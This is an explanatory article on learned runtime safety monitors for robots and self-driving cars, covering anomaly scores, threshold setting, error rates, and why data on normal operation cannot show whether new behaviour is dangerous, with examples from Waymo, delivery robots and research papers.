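# Learned Safety Monitors for Robots and Vehicles, and the Problem of Telling New Behaviour from Dangerous Behaviour

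## What a learned safety monitor does

A learned safety monitor is a model that learns from data when to warn that a robot or vehicle may be about to fail or do harm. Engineers usually train it on recordings of the machine working acceptably. It raises an alarm when the machine's behaviour, or the scene in front of its sensors, differs enough from those recordings. Researchers have built such monitors for machines including robot arms, inspection robots and aircraft landing systems.

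Suppose a delivery robot has carried meals from a restaurant to a block of flats along the same pavement for six months. One evening roadworks close the pavement, so the robot turns into an alley it has never used, crosses a car park and arrives two minutes late with the food intact. Its safety monitor raises an alarm because nothing in the six months of recordings resembles the alley. *Anomaly Detection Methods in Autonomous Robotic Missions* (Nandakumar, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes nearly the same case, in which a robot that has learnt to plan its own motion may pick a path it has never taken and still reach its goal in about the usual time. The review calls this a harmless anomaly. If the alley had ended in a flight of steps, the alarm would have been useful, but the monitor would have had the same recordings to judge from.

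### From sensor readings to an alarm

The robot's policy is the learned part that turns observations (camera images, wheel speeds, the delivery address) into actions such as steering and braking. The monitor receives the same observations and often the actions too. Some monitors also read the policy's internal activations, the intermediate numbers its neural network computes. From these inputs, the monitor computes an anomaly score, a number that grows as the situation departs further from the normal data, which are recordings of acceptable operation. Engineers set a threshold in advance, usually from recordings they kept out of training, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds it.

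*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines the monitor as a function s(τₜ) that returns one number, where τₜ is everything the robot has observed and done up to time t. The detection time is the first t at which s(τₜ) > δ, where δ is the threshold. If the score never exceeds δ, the detection time is infinite.

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a simple monitor for robot arms. It estimates how much of the task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, by taking a weighted sum of the activations of a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot actions. Successful runs supply the training labels without hand labelling, since at time t in a run of length T the remaining share is 1 − t/T. The anomaly score is the estimated remaining share minus the share that would remain at that moment in a successful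 run of average length. The method also applies to the delivery robot. If an average trip takes 20 minutes, half should remain at minute 10. An estimate of 0.7 gives a score of 0.2, which raises an alarm if the threshold is 0.15. A robot ahead of schedule gets a negative score and no alarm.

What counts as a departure depends on what the monitor measures. In the alley, a monitor that compares camera images with the normal data will produce a very high score. A progress monitor might barely react to a two-minute delay if its estimate is still accurate there, but it may not be, because the alley appears nowhere in its training data.

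Monitors also differ in how closely engineers tie them to the policy. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call a detector inside the model a "filter" and a second algorithm around it a "wrapper". (Out-of-distribution, or OOD, means unlike a model's training data.) A filter needs less computation than a wrapper, but it is less independent because its quality depends on the model it is supposed to check.

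### Why engineers model normal operation

The monitor learns a boundary around normal operation, which does not require a list of possible failures. Training a classifier to recognise the run-up to a failure would require recordings of failures, such as robots toppling off kerbs. A delivery company with reliable robots has few of these, and staging more means crashing robots near people. Hodge and colleagues list both problems, noting that some events are too rare to collect and others too expensive or dangerous. They also raise a more fundamental problem, which is that engineers often cannot say beforehand what the unfamiliar cases will be, so even a large collection covers only the failures that somebody has already met or imagined.

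*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes FIPER, a monitor that needs little data. FIPER computes one score from the robot's observations and another from its planned actions, and predicts a failure only when both scores exceed their thresholds. It sets those thresholds from a few successful runs and uses no examples of failure.

The choice is a practical one, although detectors tend to do better when they learn from labelled examples on both sides of the boundary, as Hodge and colleagues note. In simulation, where crashes do no harm, researchers can generate as many failures as they like. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for example, gave one rival detector 300 failed runs to learn from. Researchers mostly can't collect failures this way on a city pavement.

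### Familiar or new, safe or unsafe

Whether a machine's behaviour is familiar is a separate question from whether it is safe, and real machines show all four combinations. A delivery robot on its usual pavement is both familiar and safe. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has had well-documented trouble with behaviour that is familiar but dangerous, new but safe, and both new and dangerous.

Behaviour that is both familiar and unsafe is the hardest kind to picture. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the movements of other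 road users, it sometimes computed that the car was in the bus's way and should move on. Police issued 12 citations between late September and mid-November, but there were no collisions.

Slowing, stopping and pulling away are ordinary things for a car to do, and by October the fleet's own logs included cars doing them in this way. A monitor that learnt "normal" from those logs would have had no basis for flagging the behaviour. One that learnt from July's logs might have flagged the first few passes, so whether behaviour counts as familiar depends on which recordings the monitor learnt from. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the problem continued after the repair, with most of the incidents under review coming after November 2025, when Waymo said the software fix had reached every affected car.

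During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars safely handled conditions that were new, at least in scale. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day. But the cars occasionally requested confirmation before proceeding, and with nearly a third of the city dark, those requests piled up. Cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed, and Waymo eventually paused the service. The requests came from a protocol that Waymo had set up for its early deployment, but the episode still suggests how badly false alarms could disrupt a service if a whole fleet raised them at once.

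A situation can also be both new and unsafe. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). An alarm would have been correct here, but useful only if it had led the car to stop.

| Case | Example | Response of a monitor trained on normal data | Outcome |
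|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | Delivery robot on its usual pavement | No alarm | Correct |
| Familiar and unsafe | Cars pulling away past a stopped school bus | No alarm, once the logs contain such passes | Miss |
| New and safe | Delivery robot in the alley; cars at thousands of dark signals | Alarm | False alarm |
| New and unsafe | Car driving on into flood water | Alarm | Correct |

The errors in the two middle rows result from the monitor's design. Its score measures difference from past recordings, but one of those rows is unfamiliar and safe, and the other is familiar and dangerous. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made the same point about learned models in general in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They found that ranking monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that best catches the model's mistakes.

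### Anomaly, fault, novelty and unsafe behaviour

An anomaly is any departure, dangerous or not, from the monitor's model of what is normal. Harmless novelty is an anomaly that the machine handles safely. Unsafe behaviour breaks a safety requirement or leads to harm, however common it is. A fault is a defect in the machine itself.

On 15 January 2026 a Coco Robotics delivery robot stalled on a railway line in Miami. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) records that it sat there for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it, and that the company blamed a "rare hardware failure". Nobody was hurt. Human safety pilots oversee these robots, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026). The anomaly is harder to identify than the hardware fault, because delivery robots often stand still. Only the place and the length of the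 stop were abnormal, and a monitor that scored each camera frame separately could have missed the length.

In their review, Nandakumar and colleagues found that researchers disagree about how anomalies relate to faults. Some use "anomaly" to mean a fault that nobody has met before, while others treat an anomaly as the symptom of a fault, known or unknown. Nandakumar and colleagues argue for a wider sense in which an anomaly can also come from the surroundings while every part of the robot is working, as when roadworks close a pavement. Their working definition is a deviation from expected behaviour, performance or state that "may impact" the mission. A closure that causes only a harmless detour fits this definition only if "may" is read very broadly.

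The studies they reviewed use "anomaly" even more loosely. In one, a surveillance drone's anomalies were cars and blankets lying on open ground. In another, a care robot's anomaly was a breathing person on the floor. Both robots had been sent to find these things. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) sorts a robot's runs into success, known failure and "anomalous", so a familiar kind of failure does not count as an anomaly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that "fault" and "failure" also vary in meaning between standards and fields. It adopts a 2017 international standard that defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software and a failure as the loss of a required function. A claim that a monitor "detects 95% of anomalies" therefore means little unless the reader knows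 what its makers counted as an anomaly.

The data a monitor learns as normal may not match the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its designers declare it should work. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked a public set of 12,212 training images for runway detection against the range of aircraft positions and angles specified for landing. They found that only about 64% fell within that range and removed the rest before training. A monitor trained on the full set would have accepted as normal many views that the specification ruled out.

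### Where change comes from

The most visible changes are in the surroundings. Besides roadworks, Hodge and colleagues mention heavier rain or fog than the designers assumed, and a car built for American roads being used in Britain. A new job can have the same effect even in the same place, since a robot that cleans a hospital meets different situations from one that delivers medicine there.

Hardware changes too. When a camera starts to blur, or its mounting loosens and shakes, the images reaching the monitor change even though the delivery robot's street is the same.

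The policy itself can also change, through retraining or through learning in the field. Waymo's August 2025 release changed the policy while the buses and the cars stayed the same. *EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) makes such changes routine. Its robot calls for an expert when its score stays too high, stores the correction and later retrains on it. After each round, the robot may competently do things that its earlier recordings do not contain.

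An operator cannot tell from a single anomaly score whether the cause is roadworks, a loose camera or a retrained policy, and each needs a different response. The roadworks will be gone in a month, but a mechanic has to fix the camera, and the monitor may need retraining after the policy is retrained.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips and 20 end in failure. Each trip is one episode, a complete attempt at the task.

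| | Alarm in time | No alarm, or too late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed trips | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe trips | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false alarm rate is the share of safe cases on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of failures for which no alarm comes in time, here 5 out of 20, or 25%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and tends to raise the miss rate. Because failures are rare, even a 5% false alarm rate means that 49 of the 64 alarms are false, so the operator answers about three false alarms for every true one.

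The unit of a false alarm rate matters as much as the percentage. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 12,000 frames in a 20-minute trip, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would mean about 12 false alarms per trip. Bhardwaj and colleagues count by episode, so one alarm at any point in a successful run makes the whole run a false alarm. Dario and colleagues count by image, calling safe images rejected "availability cost" and dangerous images let through "residual hazard". Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers write the requirement as a false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

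AUROC, the figure research papers quote most readily, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. The 20 failures and 980 safe trips make 19,600 pairs, and if the failure has the higher score in 17,640 of them, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5. *FailureSpot* (2026) explains that AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases without requiring a choice of threshold. That makes it useful for comparing methods, but an operator cannot use it to work out how many alarms to expect or whether they will come early enough.

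Bhardwaj and colleagues computed the AUROC for the half of FIPER that detects only unfamiliar images, using 600 simulated runs of a robot arm, half of which failed. The AUROC was 0.874 when they trained the detector on all six tasks, but 0.661 when they trained it on three tasks and tested it on the other three. It probably fell because every image from a new task is unfamiliar, including those from successful runs.

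## Why data on normal behaviour cannot show whether new behaviour is dangerous

A better image detector than FIPER's might score above 0.661 on new tasks, but some of the errors would remain however good it became. They follow from the monitor's reliance on normal data alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. No complete rulebook states what the machine should do in every situation, so nobody can check each action against a rule.
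2. The machine adapts, so the range of acceptable behaviour changes after engineers have recorded the normal data.
3. The monitor has only the normal data with which to compare new behaviour.
4. Therefore a large distance from the normal data shows that behaviour is new, and leaves open whether it is dangerous.

People build autonomous systems largely because they can't write rules for every situation. A delivery company can write a rule about red lights, but not one for every badly parked van. Traditional safety assurance needs most of the safety knowledge in advance, as Hodge and colleagues point out, but the designers of an autonomous system may have only a partial description of the place where it will work, or none.

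The claim about adaptation is less secure. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), which draws on academic papers and interviews with practitioners, reports that some interviewees thought a system counts as autonomous only if it can evolve without anyone programming the new behaviour. But it also says that a rule-based system can have some autonomy and can cope with unforeseen situations unaided. The argument is weaker for such a system but still applies, because even a robot with a fixed policy does new things when roadworks close its usual pavement.

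Hodge and colleagues list faults, varying resources, changing user needs and cyber-attacks among the reasons a system's behaviour changes over its lifetime. An owner would welcome some of those changes and want to stop others, but a score that measures only distance from past behaviour does not distinguish between them.

Nandakumar and colleagues give the simplest example, a hypothetical robot that takes an unfamiliar path. The robot plans its motion by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Such a planner is partly random, so the robot could take a harmless new route on any day, and that route might differ from the recordings as much as a route into a ditch would.

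Ahn, Jung and Choi (2020), in *Deep Generative Models-Based Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Control Systems*, used a simulator of the Korea Pathfinder Lunar Orbiter's attitude control, the system that keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way. They trained two kinds of neural network to compress and rebuild the simulator's readings, using only normal data. The networks should therefore rebuild abnormal data badly, so the rebuilding error serves as the anomaly score. The researchers then injected faults, such as a failed reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft) or a false spike in the gyroscope readings.

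In one test run, the score rose about 3,500 seconds in. The researchers checked the gyroscope rates and wheel speeds and recognised a moderately large but legitimate manoeuvre. Their remedy was to reclassify it as normal and update the model. Raising the threshold would have silenced this alarm, but also the alarms for any fault that produced an equally large error. The researchers could tell the two apart here because they examined the readings themselves. This is a single incident in a simulation, with no count of how often the same thing happened elsewhere.

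### Two worlds with the same recordings

The example of the delivery robot and the alley can be used to prove the general case. Let D be the normal data and x the new observation, in which the robot's cameras show the mouth of an alley as the robot turns into it. Suppose the alley leads to a car park in world A, and to a flight of steps round a bend in world B. D is the same in both worlds because the robot has never been down the alley, and x is the same because the bend hides the steps.

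A monitor fitted only to normal data is a function m(D, x) that returns either "alarm" or "no alarm". Because D and x are the same in world A and world B, m returns the same output in both. "Alarm" is wrong in world A and "no alarm" is wrong in world B, so every choice of m is wrong in one of them.

Randomising the monitor's decision does not help. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability q, it errs with probability q in world A and 1 − q in world B. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the monitor is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof holds however large D is and however powerful the model, so ten more years of recordings from the usual pavement would not change the result.

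D cannot show which world is dangerous, even after the robot rounds the bend and its cameras pick up either steps or parked cars. The monitor can respond differently to each, but D contains no steps, so nothing in it links steps with danger. Both the steps and the car park are unfamiliar to a score fitted to D. One may happen to score higher than the other, but nothing in D shows that the higher-scoring scene is the dangerous one.

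A more serious limit is that the proof says nothing about how common such pairs of worlds are. If nearly every unfamiliar alley ended in steps, an alarm at every unfamiliar alley would be a good policy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where that assumption enters. Let b be the share of episodes that are unsafe, u(x) the frequency with which unsafe episodes produce the observation x, and s(x) the frequency with which safe ones do. Then:

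P(unsafe given x) = b·u(x) / [b·u(x) + (1 − b)·s(x)]

Normal data are a sample of safe episodes, so engineers can use them to estimate s(x), but they contain no information about u(x). Suppose one episode in 1,000 is unsafe and one safe episode in 100,000 includes a view like the alley. If unsafe episodes include that view just as rarely, the chance of danger is 0.1%, the same as before the robot turned. If one unsafe episode in 100 includes it, the chance is about 50%, and the normal data would look the same in either case.

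Anyone who treats a low s(x) as a warning is therefore assuming that u(x) is much higher. This assumption is often reasonable, because learned policies tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data. It becomes less reliable as the policy gets better at handling unfamiliar inputs. Once the robot has learnt to use alleys, the true s(x) rises while the monitor's estimate stays the same.

### A perfect density model is not enough

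The argument so far takes the estimate of s(x) for granted. Many monitors estimate it as a probability density, which measures how closely the recordings cluster around a point, and treat low density as the sign of an anomaly. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) proved that even an exact density does not determine which observations are anomalous. Their result concerns whether a monitor can detect unusual observations, a step that comes before judging whether they are dangerous.

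The trouble is that density depends on how engineers choose to describe the data. Suppose an invertible function f turns a measurement x into z = f(x). "Invertible" means that anyone can recover x from z, so no information is lost. The change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Here f′(x) is the rate at which f stretches the scale near x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

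Suppose one engineer logs the delivery robot's speed, x, in metres per second, and another logs its pace, z = 1/x, in seconds per metre. The stretching rate is 1/x², so the formula multiplies each density by x². Each engineer has a perfect density model of the quantity they log and flags any value with a density below 0.2.

| | Speed | Density by speed | Pace | Density by pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
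| Slow robot | 0.5 m/s | 0.4 | 2 s/m | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 |
| Fast robot | 2 m/s | 0.1 | 0.5 s/m | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

Two engineers can work from the same recordings, make no mistakes, and still flag different robots. If one logs speed and the other logs pace (the time taken to cover a given distance), the first flags the fast robot and passes the slow one, and the second does the reverse.

Le Lan and Dinh show that changing how data are described can change their density almost arbitrarily. If an engineer replaces every speed by its percentile in the recordings, the density becomes 1 everywhere and no speed stands out. More generally, if the original density is positive throughout a range without gaps or dents, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, some continuous, invertible change of description makes the density equal to that score at every point. Fixing the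 shape of the distribution in advance, as some methods do, does not prevent the problem. With two or more measurements, a change of description can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

They also built an example from 15,625 coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, with a few white ones that anybody would pick out as odd. White pixels are about a thousand times rarer than black ones, but they fall within a range of colours a thousand times smaller, so the two have the same density. The only low-density pixels are of one dark grey next to black, which is the rarest colour in the picture but not what a person looking for anomalies would mean.

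The practical importance of this result is less clear. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that engineers rarely choose measurements that defeat their own monitor, and the proof covers only continuous measurements. But a camera's colour tuning, image processing and reduced resolution all change the description of a scene, and people usually choose them without anomaly detection in mind. The theorem rules out a guarantee that density methods will detect anomalies. They can still work well on a particular robot, but someone has to test whether they do.

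One possible solution is to divide the density of the normal data by the density of a second, "background" distribution that represents what anomalies might look like. Changing how the data are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the speed engineer and the pace engineer would agree. But someone has to supply the background distribution, and it is in effect a guess about u(x), which is missing from the normal data. Le Lan and Dinh mention concurrent work which similarly showed that no test can separate a given source of data from an unspecified source of outliers better than chance.

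### How a new skill swamps the true alarms

When robots start behaving in new but safe ways, a monitor's alarms become a less reliable sign of danger for the operator. Suppose a fleet runs 10,000 episodes, of which 10 are unsafe. The monitor flags 95% of the unsafe episodes and 1% of the safe ones, and all the safe ones are of familiar kinds. Then the robots learn a new skill, such as cutting through car parks, and use it safely in 1,000 episodes. The monitor flags 80% of those because nothing like them appears in its normal data.

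| | Episodes | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the new skill** | | | |
| Unsafe | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Safe and familiar | 9,990 | 1% | 99.9 |
| All | 10,000 | | 109.4, of which 8.7% are real |
| **After the new skill** | | | |
| Unsafe | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Safe and familiar | 8,990 | 1% | 89.9 |
| Safe, using the new skill | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| All | 10,000 | | 899.4, of which 1.1% are real |

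Before the change, about one alarm in 12 is real. Afterwards, only about one in 95 is, and the operator has eight times as many alarms to answer. Yet the monitor does everything it was built for as well as before, catching the same share of unsafe episodes and flagging the same share of familiar safe ones.

Catching all ten unsafe episodes would barely help, since the share of alarms that are real would still be 1.1%. Halving the monitor's false alarm rate on familiar episodes would give the same result. The new skill accounts for nine alarms in ten, so the share of real alarms depends mostly on how often the monitor flags that skill. If it flagged 10% of those episodes instead of 80%, the share would be 4.8%. Even a rarely used skill can have a large effect. If the monitor flags 80% of its episodes, about 140 of them in 10,000 are enough to halve the share of real alarms.

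These numbers are made up, and the 80% in particular would vary a lot with what the monitor measures. How people respond to frequent alarms is less speculative. Ahn and colleagues write that experts in ordinary spacecraft monitoring use their judgement to set cautious alarm limits, and that the resulting frequent alarms make operators more resistant to problems and can lead to errors in troubleshooting.

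An operator in the delivery example who ignored every alarm from a car park would miss the warning when a robot drives under a reversing lorry. The operator would be tempted to ignore these alarms because doing so would remove most of the false ones. But the company has the least experience with failures of a new skill.

### Spotting unfamiliar inputs and spotting mistakes

In 2022, Guérin and colleagues measured the gap between unfamiliar inputs and inputs that a model gets wrong. They studied image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture, and defined a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly. An ideal safety monitor would reject every input outside that scope. Researchers had been using OOD detection, which aims to reject every input unlike the training data, as a stand-in for this task.

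The experiment used three collections of small images, two of animals and everyday objects and one of house numbers. The researchers paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed things the classifier had no label for. Three showed familiar things, but the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated the images. The other three contained adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to make a network fail. Testing two network designs on every pairing gave 54 scenarios.

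They then simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which set each image came from. On the sets with unknown kinds of object, it caught fewer than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median scenario. It missed the rest because they were on familiar images, which it was supposed to pass. It missed a larger share of the errors on altered images and adversarial attacks.

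Hodge and colleagues give an example of how a mistake on familiar data can arise. A sign recogniser for European roads may fail to learn one sign that was in its training images, because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. Since the sign is familiar, a detector that looks for unfamiliar images has no basis for flagging it.

The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier in the study labelled 94% of ordinary test images correctly. As the researchers increased the brightness in steps, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Distance from the training data therefore helps predict error, which is why detectors of this kind are useful. But a monitor that rejected every image at the middle setting would discard 55 correct answers for every 45 wrong ones it stopped. At the mildest setting, it would discard about four correct answers for each wrong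 one. If the classifier coped better with glare, the same monitor would discard even more correct answers for each wrong one.

The one exception was the sets with unknown kinds of thing, where the perfect detector never rejected a correct answer because a classifier with no label for "frog" cannot identify a frog correctly. A robot arm, however, may successfully pick up a mug of an unfamiliar shape, so this kind of novelty can cause false alarms on a robot even though it could not in the experiment.

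Guérin and colleagues found the mismatched rankings by comparing six real monitors. One of these draws a tight box around the network's activations on the training data. It was clearly the most cautious monitor when the task was to catch errors, but it didn't stand out when the task was to spot unfamiliar images.

One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the usual practice was to include such images among the examples of "normal". When the researchers removed the misclassified images before fitting the box monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%. This modest gain depended on knowing which of the network's answers were right, and unlabelled recordings do not contain that information.

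The study used small images, and a wrong label need not lead to a collision. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry may still brake correctly. Unfamiliarity predicts errors far from perfectly, and the study did not measure whether such errors would be dangerous in a robot.

### How far the premises hold

Nobody can write a complete rulebook, but a partial one is possible. Some safety limits apply however a machine does its job, such as a ban on stopping on a railway line, and checking them requires no recordings of normal behaviour. A monitor can use these limits to identify new behaviour as dangerous once the sensors detect the relevant fact. Data on normal behaviour still cannot show whether new behaviour is dangerous in situations the limits don't cover, and there are many of these for a machine built to act without a rule for every case.

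In many machines, the policy changes only when the maker releases new software, and the operator knows the date of each change. Engineers can collect fresh data on normal behaviour after each release and refit the monitor. This is a reasonable plan if the machine changes twice a year.

Some recent work on robots that learn from experience fits that picture. *$\pi_{0.6}^*$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA model from Physical Intelligence that improves from its own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso. The robots collect a batch of attempts, people label each one as a success or a failure and sometimes step in to correct a mistake, and the engineers retrain the policy and repeat. On the hardest tasks, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved.

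Each round is a separate release that an operator could record, but the change within a round can be large. The robots folded about 50% more T-shirts and shorts per hour after two rounds of 300 attempts each. A monitor that looks for delay would not flag a faster robot, while one that compares the robot's movements with the old recordings might flag it repeatedly. Amin and colleagues say that they updated in batches for convenience, and they name continuous updating as a promising next step.

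In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking shelves and brewing tea. As the robots worked, a central computer learnt from the results and sent an updated policy to the whole fleet every 50 training steps. In four hours the robots gathered about 60 robot-hours of experience, and the resulting policy averaged 0.95 out of 1. On the four longest tasks it averaged 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the version trained only on data collected beforehand.

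During the four hours, training changed only the part of that system's policy that generates actions, not the part that processes images and instructions. A monitor that reads only the image-processing activations would therefore get the same numbers for the same scene before and after an update, even if the robot now acted quite differently.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots shared what they had learnt. Different robots could be running different versions of the policy at once, so there was not always a single current version. The success rate at packaging phones, a task with several stages, rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. After the initial training, people only labelled each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene, without supplying further demonstrations or corrections.

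Operators of these systems can, in principle, find out when each robot was updated, because a central computer can log which version it was running. All three experiments also used robot arms on set tasks, with people marking the results, which is far more controlled than driving a car through a city. But fast updating undermines the plan to refit the monitor after every change, because fresh normal data take time to collect. By the time engineers have enough recordings of one version, the fleet may be running another.

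The reply has a deeper weakness, which also applies to slow releases. A release date shows when new behaviour may begin but not whether that behaviour is safe. Waymo knew the date of its August 2025 release, but refitting a monitor to that autumn's unsorted driving data would have included the school-bus violations in the monitor's examples of normal behaviour.

Real faults also keep happening while a fleet learns. In the 96-robot run, local faults occurred every 22 minutes on average, though they took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time. An anomaly monitor on that fleet would have had to deal with these faults while the policy kept finding new ways to succeed.

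## Building the model of normal behaviour and setting the alarm threshold

Data from normal operation cannot show which new behaviour is dangerous, so the engineers' choices largely determine which harmless novelty sets off the alarm and which failures go unnoticed. They choose a signal to measure, collect normal data, fit a model, turn its output into a score and set a threshold, and the early choices limit the later ones. For example, if the signal stays the same when a robot drops a cup, no threshold will detect the drop.

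### Choosing the signal

A camera records things that appear in no other signal, such as a spill on the floor or a person in the way. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-based monitor for surgical robots. It uses images partly because cables drive the instruments and the tip can move differently from the command, so the commands do not show what the robot did. The monitor scores short sequences of images because each frame of a slipping needle may look ordinary even when the change between frames does not.

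Images also change for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored two-armed robots plugging in cables in a data centre. They warn that their monitor may flag a harmless change, such as a new background colour.

The policy's internal features, or activations, are more compact than the images, and training tends to keep the information the policy needs to choose actions. But a monitor that uses these features will also miss what the policy misses. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that scores learned from such features and the robot's joint readings sometimes depended mostly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on visual detail.

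A monitor that uses only the robot's actions is unaffected by changes in paint or lighting unless they change how the robot moves. Many policies plan several moves ahead and then replan before finishing, so consecutive plans overlap. STAC, a monitor of this kind, compares the overlapping parts, and a large disagreement suggests that the policy is erratic. A policy that consistently does the wrong thing gets a low disagreement score, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs this kind of check with a separate one for lack of progress.

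Whole trajectories record the order and duration of events, so a monitor that uses them could detect that a delivery robot has stood still for too long. However, a trajectory is complete only after the trip ends, and any new route will look abnormal.

| Signal | Harmless novelty it tends to flag | Danger it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | New paint, lighting or background | Faults that barely change the picture, such as a weak brake |
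| Policy's internal features | Unfamiliar objects that the policy handles well | Whatever the policy itself overlooks |
| Actions | Replanning around a pedestrian, or a new way of moving | A smooth, consistent and wrong course |
| Whole trajectories | A new route or order of work | Brief faults, and harm that comes before the trip ends |

Some monitors combine two signals to offset these weaknesses, as FIPER does.

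### Collecting the normal data

Somebody has to decide which recordings are normal. For a robot arm this is fairly easy, because a run counts as normal if the task succeeded. A boat that patrols a lake has no such clear test of success, so an expert may have to review and approve its tracks.

Engineers need separate recordings for fitting the model and for setting the threshold. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so its anomaly scores are lower on the training data. If engineers set the threshold from those scores, it will be too low, and the monitor will raise more false alarms than they intended.

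The recordings used to train the model and those used to set the threshold may even come from different operators. Huang and colleagues trained their model on an expert's demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each real-robot task. They set the threshold using successful runs by the learned policy that the monitor would watch in use. A learned policy may hesitate or jerk where a surgeon would not, and with a threshold based on the surgeon's runs, the monitor could flag all of this as abnormal.

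Harmless behaviour can raise a monitor's score if it is rare in the recordings of normal behaviour. In Ward and colleagues' data, attempts to grab a cable were only a small part of the normal recordings. The monitor's score rose during three attempts that the robot aborted, none of which was a failure. It also rose sharply before the robot dropped a cable. Adding more recordings of aborted grabs would probably lower the harmless peaks, but the engineers would first have to notice that such grabs were scarce.

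### SelfOracle and the rebuilt camera image

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an early monitor for cars whose neural networks steer from camera images. SelfOracle learns only from good driving and tries to predict when a simulated car will crash or leave the road.

The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. The researchers trained it on images from laps of three tracks. The score is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′, over all n pixel values:

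e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

A single odd frame can raise this error without affecting the driving, so SelfOracle compares the average of the last few errors with the threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. This is a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. It suits the purpose because, if the error at each pixel follows a bell curve, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma curve. The engineer then picks an acceptable false alarm rate ε and sets the threshold θ so that a share ε of the curve lies above it:

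θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

Here F(e) is the share of the fitted curve below an error of e. In one example the fit had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, giving an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. On that curve 5% of errors exceed 0.056 and 1% exceed 0.065, so these are the thresholds for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.01.

The researchers ran 72 simulations, testing three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition matched the training data. The others added rain, snow, fog, a day-night cycle, or that cycle combined with one kind of weather. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, about three seconds each. An alarm counted as predicting a crash only if its window ended at least 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before the crash.

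These are the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most misbehaviours at ε = 0.05:

| ε | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in new weather or light | Misbehaviours predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows | 56% |

Stocco and Calzana report the 77% with a 1% false alarm rate in their introduction, but their detailed results give a false alarm rate of 4.6% at that setting. To keep the rate below 1%, an engineer would have had to accept 56% instead of 77%.

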